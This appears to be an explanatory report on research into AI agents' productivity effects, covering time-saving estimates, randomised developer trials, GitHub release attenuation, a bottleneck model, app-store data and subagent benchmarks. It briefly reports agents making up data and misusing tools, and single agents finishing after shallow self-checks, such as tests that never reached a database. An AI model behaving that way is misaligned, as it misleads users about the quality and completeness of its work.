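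The researchers also used a language model, given only the users' messages, to estimate the average human time, which came to 227 minutes. This avoids the problem of wasted steps, but nobody checked the estimate against people doing the work. In interviews with 25 active users, those who gave figures reported a median speedup of about 25 times. People who kept using the product presumably found it helpful, so they are likely to give higher estimates than people who tried it once and left.

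Even so, the assumptions would have to be very wrong to reverse the result. Computer would still save time unless the estimated minutes per action were about seven times too high, or oversight took about four hours instead of ten minutes. A typical user is very unlikely to spend four hours reviewing a document. So Computer probably saves time on tasks that it completes properly and that people would otherwise have done by hand, though the estimate of 87% saved is much less certain.

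Those two conditions matter a lot. Someone who asks Search how to build a website may only want to know what is involved. If she would never have spent four hours building it, an agent that builds it gives her a website but doesn't save her four hours. In another part of the study, 23% of requests to Computer involved at least one kind of task that never appeared in the same users' Search requests. For work like this, the gain is whatever the result is worth to the user, which the study can't measure.

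The quality of the results is also uncertain. The researchers looked for signs of dissatisfaction in the user's next message, such as a correction or a repeated request. They found clear signs after 1.3% of responses from Computer and 2.9% from Search. But users complain only about mistakes they notice, and mistakes are harder to notice in a finished spreadsheet than in a short answer. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with human workers on tasks from a wide range of occupations. The agents were 88% to 97% faster, similar to Perplexity's estimate, but their work was worse, and some of them made up data or misused their tools.

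### When handing over a task pays off

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* also has a simple model of when to use an agent. Every task has a fixed cost and a cost for each step. With a chatbot the fixed cost is low, because you just type a question, but you have to carry out each step yourself. With an agent you spend longer explaining the task and reviewing the result, but each step is cheap. If *s* is the number of steps, the cost of a task is:

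cost = fixed cost + (cost per step × *s*)

The agent is cheaper once the task has more steps than

(extra fixed cost of the agent) ÷ (saving per step)

The study estimates that a step takes 2.66 minutes with Search and 0.46 with Computer, a saving of 2.2 minutes. If briefing and checking the agent takes ten extra minutes, using it saves time overall on tasks of five or more steps. If it takes an extra hour, the task must have at least 28 steps. This is why it can make sense to use an agent to prepare a report and a chatbot to look up one number in it.

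The researchers found that the estimated time advantage grew by 2.4 minutes with each additional action by the agent. This fits the model, but most of the increase comes from the method, because each action that changes something also adds minutes to the estimate of how long a human would take. The result also held when they used the language model's estimates, which don't have this problem.

Review time is fixed in this model, but in practice a longer job usually leaves more to check. If each step takes one minute to check, the saving per step drops from 2.2 minutes to 1.2, and the break-even point rises from five steps to nine. If checking a step takes as long as the agent saves on it, delegation never saves time, however long the task is. In the model, delegation is therefore best suited to work that is slow to produce and quick to check, such as a program with a good set of tests.

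The model also leaves out cases where the agent fails and the user then has to do everything by hand. Even with such failures, delegation saves time on average if delegating the task takes less time than the agent's success rate multiplied by the time the task takes by hand. With the study's figures of 36 and 269 minutes, a success rate of only 14% would be enough, provided the user recognises every failure within those ten minutes of oversight. A missed error, such as a wrong figure that reaches a client, could do enough harm to outweigh the time saved by many successful delegations.

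### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

METR's randomised trial from early 2025 is the best-known evidence against large gains. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). But the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

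Random assignment avoids the GitHub study's main weakness. The same developers worked with and without AI, so the difference can't be due to keener developers being more likely to adopt it. But the result is now mainly of historical interest, because the data are from February to June 2025 and Claude Code first appeared that February. The study still shows that developers can be badly wrong about how much a tool helps them.

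The developers' choice of which tasks to submit may also partly explain the slowdown. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The participant also left out large, open-ended projects, where AI might have helped more.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown, so neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect.

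This time the selection problem was much worse. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

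Withholding a few tasks from a trial can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI makes no difference to eight of them but cuts the other two from 20 hours each to 2. If she withholds those two, the trial will show no effect, although AI would have saved her 36 hours. One participant also completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

More autonomous tools made the problem worse in another way. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, and then found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Time per task is not a sensible measure for a developer who has three agents running, because it only works when a person does one thing at a time.

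METR thinks the true gains were probably larger than its estimates, and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. The follow-up therefore undermines any claim that AI still slows experienced developers down, but METR considers the data very weak evidence of how much faster they were.

Asking people directly doesn't solve the problem. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said that AI made them about three times as fast and multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. Looking back, they estimated that AI was already multiplying that value by 1.3 in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different groups, so both results could be right. But METR's staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

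### Do the studies really disagree?

The gains on GitHub and the results of METR's second trial differ less when similar developers are compared. METR's participants had a median of ten years' experience, so they probably resemble the most active developers on GitHub more than the average one. Synchronous agents raised commits by 12% to 25% in the two most active tenths of developers. If tasks take 18% less time, a developer can finish about 22% more of them in the same number of hours. Commits and task times aren't equivalent measures, and METR's estimates are too uncertain to confirm that the results agree, but the difference between them doesn't mean that one of the studies must be wrong.

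Sarkar's study of tens of thousands of users of the code editor Cursor also found a more moderate effect. Companies merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor made its agent the default, according to the summary in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*. Changing the default affects people who would not have sought out an agent, so keen adopters should distort the result less. Merged pull requests are also a better measure, because somebody had to accept each one. The 39% gain is far below 109%, but it would still be large for a change to one tool.

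Agents probably raise developers' output more than autocomplete did. It is less clear that autonomy is the reason, because the more autonomous tools also came with better models. These studies also don't show that a developer would gain by giving the same agent more freedom. To test that, researchers would have to vary how often people step in while keeping the model and the tasks the same.

### The effect of subagents

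None of these studies isolates the effect of subagents. Perplexity's Computer can delegate to subagents, but the study compares the whole product with Search, so any benefit from subagents is combined with the benefits of running code, editing files and working for longer. Demirer and colleagues can identify commits in the GitHub data as agents' work only when they are in asynchronous agents' own pull requests, and don't separate out those that subagents helped with. METR randomised whether developers could use AI but didn't randomise whether their agents could delegate.

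Researchers could test this directly by running the same model on the same tasks, with and without permission to start subagents. Both versions would need the same number of tokens, since the version with subagents might otherwise do better just by using more.

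## Why do large gains on tasks become small gains in finished output?

Users benefit from a commit or a pull request only once it becomes part of a working product. To find out how much of the gain reaches working products, Demirer and colleagues repeated their comparison of adopters and matched non-adopters at six stages of software production. The results concern agents in general, not subagents.

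| Change after adoption | Lines of code | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Repositories | Releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autocomplete | 228% | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Synchronous agents | 741% | 187% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Asynchronous agents | 658% | 52% | 34% | 72% | 14% | No estimate |

The repositories column counts the different projects a developer contributed to each week. On these averages, a developer who adopts a synchronous agent changes more than eight times as many lines of code as before, but is involved in only six releases for every five before. The paper's term for this shrinking of a gain through later stages is attenuation.

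In their headline comparison, Demirer and colleagues set a 180% gain in commits against a 30% gain in releases, but only the commit figure includes asynchronous agents. The release figure adds up the gains from autocomplete and synchronous agents. There is no release figure for asynchronous agents because the ones in the study can't publish releases themselves, and the researchers couldn't isolate how much the agents' code contributed to releases that people published. Without asynchronous agents, the gain in commits would be about 145%, which is still much larger than the gain in releases.

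### How reliable is the release figure?

The 20% is an average over products with very different results. Of the three synchronous tools, only Claude Code had a clearly positive effect, with releases rising by 29% among people who adopted it. The increases were 1% for GitHub's synchronous agent and 0.2% for Codex, and neither is distinguishable from zero. The average also includes people who adopted GitHub's asynchronous agent, whose releases rose by 38%. Some of that rise may be due to the agent, because the count covers whole repositories and can't separate the agent's work from the person's.

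Some of the increase might also have happened without AI. Among developers who adopted Docker, the non-AI packaging tool, releases rose by 12%. Subtracting this from the 20% increase leaves about 8%, which is within the margin of error of zero. This subtraction probably understates AI's effect, since Docker itself may well make software easier to release.

The result also depends on how the researchers counted releases. For each week, they took the projects a developer had committed code to in the past twelve weeks and counted how many put out a release. If agents lead her to contribute to more projects, this number can rise even if no project releases more often. The count can also miss gains, because each release counts once however much it contains. A team that releases an update every month and doubles the number of features in each one would show no gain.

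The release estimate also covers only about 12% of the adopters in the commit estimate, because the researchers could only calculate a percentage change for developers who had a release on record in the eleven weeks before adoption. These developers are probably more active than the rest, and active developers gain less in percentage terms at every stage. Part of the fall from 109% to 20% may therefore reflect this difference in samples. The restriction also leaves out anyone who published a first release after getting an agent.

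Synchronous agents produced smaller gains among more active developers, who were ranked into tenths separately on each measure. In the fifth tenth, counting from the least active, lines of code rose by 220%, commits by 91% and releases by 35%, so the gains still shrink, but less steeply. In the second most active tenth, the increases were 14%, 25% and 10%, so commits rose more than lines of code. In the most active tenth, lines and releases hardly changed. The researchers capped extreme values, which probably affects the busiest developers most, so the true effects at the top may be somewhat larger. Even so, a company whose projects already release often has little reason to expect a 20% increase in releases.

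### A model of the bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues use the weak-link argument from economics to explain why gains shrink between tasks and finished output. When a product needs several inputs that can't easily replace one another, the scarcest input limits output. They argue that in software, the scarce input is the human work of checking code, combining it and preparing it for release.

In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage below with effort at that stage. A pull request, for instance, needs commits, but it also needs somebody to decide which ones belong together and to check them. AI can contribute to the effort at a stage in two ways. If the developer does the work herself with AI's help, her effective effort is

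e = B × h

Here *h* is her own effort, such as hours of work, and *B* is the factor by which AI multiplies it (1 without AI). If an agent does the work and she reviews it, the effective effort is

e = min(a, φ × h)

Here *h* is the effort a person puts into reviewing, *a* is the agent's output, and *φ* is how much of that output the person can review per unit of effort. The output that counts is the smaller of *a* and *φ* × *h*. Suppose a team has ten hours a week for reviewing and can check two pull requests an hour, so *φ* × *h* is 20. If its agents produce 15 pull requests that week, all 15 count. If they produce 60, only 20 count, and the other 40 are worth nothing until someone reviews them.

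The output of the stage is then

y = [α × x^ρ + (1 − α) × e^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

In this formula, *y* is the stage's output, *x* is the output of the stage below, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight on *x*. The most important symbol is *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If *σ* is above 1, plenty of code can largely make up for a lack of reviewing. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, and near zero the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. *ρ* is a convenient way to write *σ* in the formula.

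Now suppose AI multiplies the output of the stage below by *A*, and effort at this stage stays the same. The stage's own output is multiplied by

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

The new symbol, *θ*, is the percentage by which the stage's output would rise if the output of the stage below rose by 1%, starting from the situation before AI.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that *σ* is about 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. Take *θ* to be 0.5 for illustration, and let the output of one stage triple:

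- 3^−3 is about 0.037, and half of that is 0.0185.
- Adding the other half, 0.5, gives 0.5185.
- Raising this to the power −1/3 gives about 1.24, so the next stage produces 24% more.
- Putting 1.24 back into the formula as *A* gives about 1.10, so the stage after that produces only 10% more.

If the first stage's output were unlimited, *A^ρ* would shrink to zero and leave 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26. The next stage could therefore produce at most 26% more, however good the AI became. Tripling the first stage's output already achieves nearly all of this gain.

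The cap depends heavily on *σ*. With *θ* still at 0.5, output could at most double if *σ* were 0.5 or increase eightfold if *σ* were 0.75. If *σ* were 1 or more, there would be no cap.

### How much weight can the estimate bear?

The researchers estimated *σ* from the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete helps only with writing code, while agents help at several stages. They took the 228% increase in lines of code as the starting gain and looked for the single pair of *θ* and *σ* values that best reproduced the gains at the five later stages. The best fit was about 0.75 for *θ* and 0.25 for *σ*. With these values, the formula gives gains of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9%, close to the measured 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%.

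The good fit is less impressive than it looks because it starts from the lines-of-code figure, which is unreliable. Lines of code also rose by 179% for GitHub Pro and 183% for Docker, neither of which is an AI product. Docker also had larger effects than autocomplete on files, pull requests and releases. The non-AI products had much smaller effects than agents, but Demirer and colleagues make this claim about AI tools in general, and it does not hold for autocomplete. Copying in one ready-made package can add thousands of lines of code, so much of autocomplete's steep drop after the first stage may be due to the erratic measure. The method treats a steep first drop as a sign that code and human effort are poor substitutes, so it may have underestimated *σ*.

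The paper describes its model as highly stylised and its parameters as suggestive. The idea of a bottleneck doesn't depend on the exact parameter values, but the 26% cap does. That cap partly reflects an assumed *θ* of 0.5. With the fitted *θ* of 0.75, unlimited output at one stage would raise the next stage's output by up to 59%.

### Why it matters where a tool helps

A gain at an early stage shrinks as it passes through the later ones. In the fitted model, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, because five more stages follow. Autocomplete would already have delivered nearly all of that increase. A tool that directly doubled pull requests would raise releases by about 25%, because only two stages remain. A modest tool for reviewing or releasing software can therefore raise final output more than a much more powerful tool for writing code.

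Agents could exceed the 9% limit by also helping with the work that comes after coding, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. When Demirer and colleagues put the synchronous agents' 741% into the formula as if these agents only wrote code, it predicted less than a third of the measured gains in files, commits and pull requests. Help with later work is the likely reason, and it would also fit asynchronous agents' larger effect on pull requests than on commits. The researchers expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over more of the later stages.

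### What happens if subagents multiply the output?

The study doesn't cover subagents, so this example is an inference from its model. Suppose the team that can review 20 pull requests a week lets its agents start subagents, and the number of pull requests rises from 15 to 45 a week. Finished output would rise only from 15 to 20, a gain of one third from three times as much agent work. If the team already had 20 or more pull requests a week, it would gain nothing and still pay for the extra tokens.

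This applies mainly when subagents work in parallel to produce more things for people to review. Subagents that look up documentation or run tests for a single pull request don't add to the review queue, and they may make the result easier to check, which would raise *φ*.

People can also merge code they have barely looked at, a possibility the model leaves out. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to use AI to double their merged pull requests. By April 2026 they had almost done so, mostly with the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

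The company therefore got past the bottleneck by changing its review process. The share of changes that developers later reversed and the number of fixes after merging both stayed flat, which suggests that the new process did no obvious damage. But these measures include only faults that somebody noticed. The company also gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound on what others can expect.

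Other companies may just end up with more work waiting for review. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but reviews took 91% longer, and the companies didn't deploy software measurably more often or faster. This evidence is weaker than the other two studies because it comes from a vendor and the teams compared may have differed in other ways, but it fits the same pattern.

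### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four software marketplaces. If agents make developers more productive, more apps should appear there, and if those apps are any good, people should use them.

The number of new apps rose on most platforms. Apple's App Store added between 30,000 and 50,000 apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 in mid-2026, although that rise began before agents were common. New apps on Google Play had a long decline to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

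Apple's increase is much larger than a 20% rise in releases would suggest. Many of the new apps may come from people who weren't developers before. The GitHub estimates cover only developers with an established record of activity and exclude app-building tools for beginners, so they leave these people out.

The new apps attracted little use. For each month's new apps, the researchers added up use over the following three months, measured by downloads on Google Play and Chrome and by ratings on the App Store, because Apple doesn't publish downloads. The totals for Apple and Google Play were about the same in 2025 as in 2024, and Chrome's continued to fall. If each new app had found even a small audience of its own, the totals should have grown with the number of apps.

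More recent data fit this. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that the number of new App Store apps doubled in the first half of 2026, while downloads rose by only 2% (Mendes, 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*). That amounts to about 560,000 new apps in six months, compared with about 600,000 in all of 2025 (Sellers, 2026, *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*).

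Total use could stay flat even if users were better off, because someone who switches to an app that suits her better may not spend more time on her phone. Demirer and colleagues reject this possibility because a growing share of new apps attract almost no users. During 2025, the share of new App Store apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

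That argument isn't conclusive, because the number of new apps was growing too. If that number doubled while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise by a third. A few people may therefore have found apps they prefer, but the data rule out a large increase in the use of new software so far.

### Could something else explain the gap?

Agents write wordier code, which inflates the number of lines and perhaps files. That could account for much of the drop in gains between lines of code and commits. It can't explain why pull requests rose by 65% and releases by only 20%, because neither count depends on how long the code is. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the additional pull requests were larger than before, and more of them were features and bug fixes, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting the same work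 into more pull requests.

Low quality is a better explanation for the app stores. When an app takes a weekend to build instead of six months, people will publish ideas they would once have dropped, and most of these will find few users. Even a good developer may publish too early. Demirer and colleagues note that somebody still has to test an app, polish it and adapt it to what users want, so this work may be another human bottleneck after release. But they can judge quality only from ratings and downloads, which also depend on whether anyone finds the app.

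Users may be slow to find new apps. Three months is a short time to build an audience, and the study had barely a year of data on apps from the period when agents were available. Users also have limited time and see only the first few search results, so twice as many apps might compete for the same attention even if they were as good as the old ones. The study's data can't distinguish this from low quality. Following the apps from 2025 for longer could help, since good apps that were hard to find should gain users over time while poor ones shouldn't. But neither explanation accounts for the small rise in releases on GitHub, because a project can publish a release whether or not anybody uses it.

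The remaining possibility is that organisations haven't yet moved people to the stages that now limit output. The model holds effort at the later stages fixed, which its authors describe as a significant simplification. In the earlier example, tripling output at one stage raised the next stage's output by 24%. If the team also put 50% more effort into the next stage, the formula would give a gain of 82%. Developers who spend less time writing code should have some time for this, although reviewing a complicated change may need someone who knows that part of the program.

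Demirer takes this view himself. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, he thinks the findings reflect workflows from before AI, and he advises forming smaller teams and moving resources to merging, releasing and maintaining software. If he is right, the way companies are organised partly explains why gains on tasks shrink before release, and releases should keep rising as companies adjust. In the GitHub data, the effect on releases grew gradually after adoption, but the ordinary delay between writing code and shipping it would produce the same pattern.

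## When does splitting work among subagents beat using one agent?

Splitting a task among subagents typically costs about two to five times as much as giving it to one agent, and in most controlled tests it improves the result only slightly. Splitting helps more when the parts of the task are independent, when a single agent has stalled after many hours, or when a single agent would stop before checking its work properly. These findings cover subagents and other multi-agent systems.

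### Why the budgets need to match

Five agents usually answer exam-style questions better than one, but five tries would beat one even if the agents never communicated. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) cites results from Choi and colleagues, averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. A single answer was correct 67.0% of the time, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. A majority vote of the same agents' answers before the debate was correct 74.7% of the time, so debating used more computation and lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points.

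Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the same problem across nine studies. Of 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model, 53 showed no gain once that model could also answer several times. The multi-agent systems were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than baselines with repeated answers or a matched budget.

Giving both sides the same number of answers may still not be fair, because debating agents also have to read one another's messages. A debate among *K* agents over *T* rounds uses as many tokens as this number of separate answers:

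K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

Here *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one question and answer. With five agents, two rounds and *r* at 0.5, the debate uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers, so the fair comparison is with a vote among 20 such answers.

If every agent has the same information, passing it between them can't add any and can lose some. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested three model families on questions that require combining several facts. Single agents matched or beat multi-agent systems when both could use the same number of tokens for reasoning.

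Experiments in which agents debate exam questions are a poor guide to delegation, because a subagent that reads forty files gives the lead agent new information. Researchers have to test agents on long jobs to find out whether that information is worth the money.

### Building a program from scratch

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compares how well OpenAI's Codex builds whole programs with and without permission to delegate. It uses 30 randomly chosen tasks from each of two benchmarks. In NL2Repo, the agent gets a written specification of a software library. In ProgramBench, it also gets a working copy of the program it has to rebuild, which it can run and compare with its own version. Each program's score is the share of hidden tests it passes. When allowed to delegate, the lead agent could run up to 20 subagents at once, and in the main tests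 with GPT-5.6 Sol it always used some.

| Benchmark and model | Score, one agent | Score, with subagents | Cost, one agent | Cost, with subagents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

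Subagents raised the score by about 1 to 5 points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. The costs all use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so they compare token use. The gains are small compared with the variation between runs. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. More than half of the 4.7-point gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from one program, on which the single agent scored 13.0% and the team scored 87.7%.

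At equal cost, the single agent matched or beat the team on both benchmarks. The team was faster on NL2Repo, averaging 19 minutes per run instead of 27. NL2Repo tests each module separately, so modules written in parallel start passing tests early. ProgramBench tests the whole program, so nothing passes until an agent has connected the parts. The lead agent wrote the connecting file later than a single agent did, and with GPT-5.6 Sol the two setups took about the same time overall.

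When Codex used GPT-5.6 Luna for the subagents, the team cost more than a single Sol agent on both benchmarks and scored about 2 points lower, even though Luna's input price is about a twentieth of Sol's. *Delegent* (2026), however, reports that a system designed to pass work to a small, cheap model reduced costs without hurting performance, although short coding tasks took about twice as long. Whether a cheap model saves money probably depends on which work it gets.

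### Building web apps

*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, describes a similar test on 50 web apps. Each setup built every app once, and AI agents graded the apps by clicking through them in a browser. Vals AI also varied reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons. Each cell below gives the single agent's result first, then the team's.

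| Model and effort | Score | Mean cost per app | Median minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12.4 → 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, max | 89.0% → 90.4% | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38.4 → 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20.3 → 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 89.8% → 93.2% | $23.77 → $122 | 74.7 → 174.1 |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as a single agent, and only the 7.3-point gain for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort was statistically significant. That gain may not come entirely from delegation, because the lead agent's instruction to delegate also covered integrating and verifying the result, and the single agent didn't get that instruction.

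The money was also better spent on higher effort or a different model. Raising GPT-6 Sol's effort to the maximum added 11.4 points without any subagents, though it cost more than the medium-effort team and took three times as long. A single Opus 5.5 agent at medium effort scored higher than GPT-6 Sol's best team and cost less than half as much.

Opus 5.5's teams were slower because they did much of their work in sequence. The lead agent usually wrote down how the parts of the app should fit together, then sent out builders and testers in waves, each of which had to wait for the one before.

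### Where the extra tokens go

At each step, an agent's software normally sends the model the whole conversation again. *The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Writer, shows that the total input therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In principle, this favours subagents, because each one carries only its own history. For this reason, Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends them for side tasks such as tracing how an existing service handles logins.

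Suppose the instructions and specification take 5,000 tokens, each step adds 1,000, and an agent rereads everything so far at every step. A single agent that takes 40 steps reads 980,000 tokens in total. If four subagents take 10 steps each, together they read 380,000. But subagents often reread the same files and repeat the same searches as one another. If each one needs more than 18 steps, the four together read more than the single agent did, even before counting the lead agent.

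In practice, each subagent seems to do far more than a quarter of the work. In Vals AI's test at maximum effort, Opus 5.5's subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per app, meaning input the provider had kept from an earlier call. The lead agent read another 17 million, while the single agent working alone read 55 million. Providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for stored input, but this repeated input still accounted for most of the extra cost.

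### An instruction to check the work

On ProgramBench, subagents helped more with hard programs, partly because single agents stopped too early. Lyu and colleagues read 17 single-agent runs by hand, and in every one the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. For a database tool, the agent's tests never connected to a database.

The researchers gave a single agent one extra instruction to run the original program through all its commands and options and record the results before writing any code, then check its own version against those results before finishing. On a tool for managing database structure, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47% alone, 75% alone with the instruction, and 77% with subagents.

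Across 16 hard programs, the instruction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%. Subagents raised the score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%. Since a plain run cost $5.99, a run with the instruction cost about $8.99 (5.99 × 1.5) and a run with subagents about $22.46 (5.99 × 3.75). A company with $360 to spend on such programs could choose between these options:

| Setup | Cost per program | Average score | Programs for $360 |
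| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | $5.99 | 56.4% | 60 |
| One agent told to check | $8.99 | 63.1% | 40 |
| Lead agent with subagents | $22.46 | 65.2% | 16 |

With the checking agent, the company could rebuild 40 programs for what the team would charge against the budget for 16, at an average score only 2.1 points lower. If the company has just 16 programs to rebuild, the checking agent would save about $216. The team costs about $13.50 more per program, or roughly $6.40 per extra percentage point. That could be worth paying for an important program, but the obvious first step is to try the checking instruction.

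The instruction was less dependable than the averages suggest. Its median gain was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for subagents, so a few large improvements account for much of the average. The instruction also needs an existing program to compare with, which most projects don't have. On four hard NL2Repo tasks, Lyu and colleagues instead told a single agent to check every example in the specification, and it scored lower on all four. The original instruction did little for the two later GPT models.

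However, similar effects have appeared elsewhere. On the database-structure tool, Opus 5.5 scored 81.7% alone, 91.5% with the instruction, and 91.1% when the researchers simply made it keep working for four hours. Lyu and colleagues also cite a study by Samway and colleagues, who built their own team of agents and ran it on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. A prompt alone recovered part of that team's gain too, although its largest gains were on easy tasks.

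### Fresh context and separate modules

To rule out early stopping as the explanation for a team's advantage, Lyu and colleagues made agents keep working on three hard programs, for up to 20 hours with one agent and usually up to 4 hours with a team. At equal cost, the team ended clearly ahead of the single agent on a program that displays differences between files, close to it on a tool that compresses web style sheets, and behind it on a compiler.

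One possible advantage of subagents is that they start with an empty conversation. To test this, the researchers had two agents continue from code that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours. One resumed the old conversation, and the other started a new one, which was cleared every three hours. The second agent made faster progress in the first hour in all six comparisons, although the final scores were usually close. In one case, the resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the only unfinished item in its notes, and six hours later it passed no more tests than before. Agents starting afresh ran broader checks and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

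Restarting with a team of agents improved results faster than restarting with one agent, but the gains were no larger for the same spending. A user whose agent has stalled can therefore get much of the benefit by opening a new single-agent session.

Teams also wrote more modular code. On the file-comparison program, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team wrote 22 files. Clearing the conversation didn't close the gap with that model, so Lyu and colleagues suggest that the code's structure explains the gap. This is only an association based on a few runs, but a well-divided program is plausibly easier to keep improving.

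Dividing a program creates problems where the parts meet. On the compiler, the lead agent added a check that rejected any line followed by a line break, which occurs in every program that imports another file. It missed the problem because the 27 tests it then ran were all on one-line programs. In a separate run on an interpreter for the Lua programming language, the lead agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent was assigned to provide it. This accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed.

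### When the lead agent divides the work badly

*SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested delegation on a task that is hard to split. An agent had 12 hours and four graphics processors (GPUs) to build software that runs a large language model for many users, and was scored on simulated income per GPU-hour. Neither GPT-6.1 Sol nor Opus 5.5 started any subagents when they were optional, so the researchers required at least five delegated tasks.

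| Model | Income, one agent | Income, subagents required | Cost, one agent | Cost, subagents required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $9.70 | $2.09 | $42.78 | $69.86 |
| Opus 5.5 | $7.31 | $10.32 | $55.83 | $101.63 |

Working alone, GPT-6.1 Sol replaced the basic server it had been given with a new design within an hour. As the lead agent for 18 subagents, it assigned them small pieces of the old server to improve, and it agreed when one of them advised against a full redesign. It kept all the GPUs for itself, so every experiment had to wait for it. It spent about 28% of its actions on coordination and completed 8 full tests, compared with 21 when it worked alone.

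Opus 5.5 started six subagents and gave each one that wrote or tested GPU code its own processor. Those subagents could test their own changes while the lead agent kept control of the server.

Each result comes from a single run, so these figures can't show that delegation hurts one model and helps the other. GPT-6.1 Sol earned between $1.55 and $6.29 when it worked alone at lower effort settings, so a score of $2.09 isn't unusual for it. Opus 5.5 stopped after about seven hours in the single-agent run used for comparison. In another run alone, at medium effort, it earned $11.07 at a cost of $90.77, so it earned more and cost less than it did with subagents. The logs are more informative than the scores because they show how a bad division of work can rule out the best solution.

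Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an even harder case of interdependent work. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. The agents were peers who shared a forum and code repository, though some swarms had assigned roles or a chief executive agent. These arrangements made little difference, and all the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, and their interfaces were baffling.

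Older models opened hundreds of pull requests but merged few of them, because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by keeping each agent mostly to its own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents both shared code and merged most of their work. Merging more code still didn't produce a good game. Anthropic didn't report results for an agent working alone, so a lone agent might have failed too.

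### Searching in many places

Teams do better when agents can search separately and one agent's mistake doesn't harm the others' work. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 very hard research mathematics problems. Agents working independently solved 35% of them, and a team of four solved 57%. A more structured system, which explored several approaches and then had a team check each promising answer, solved 78%.

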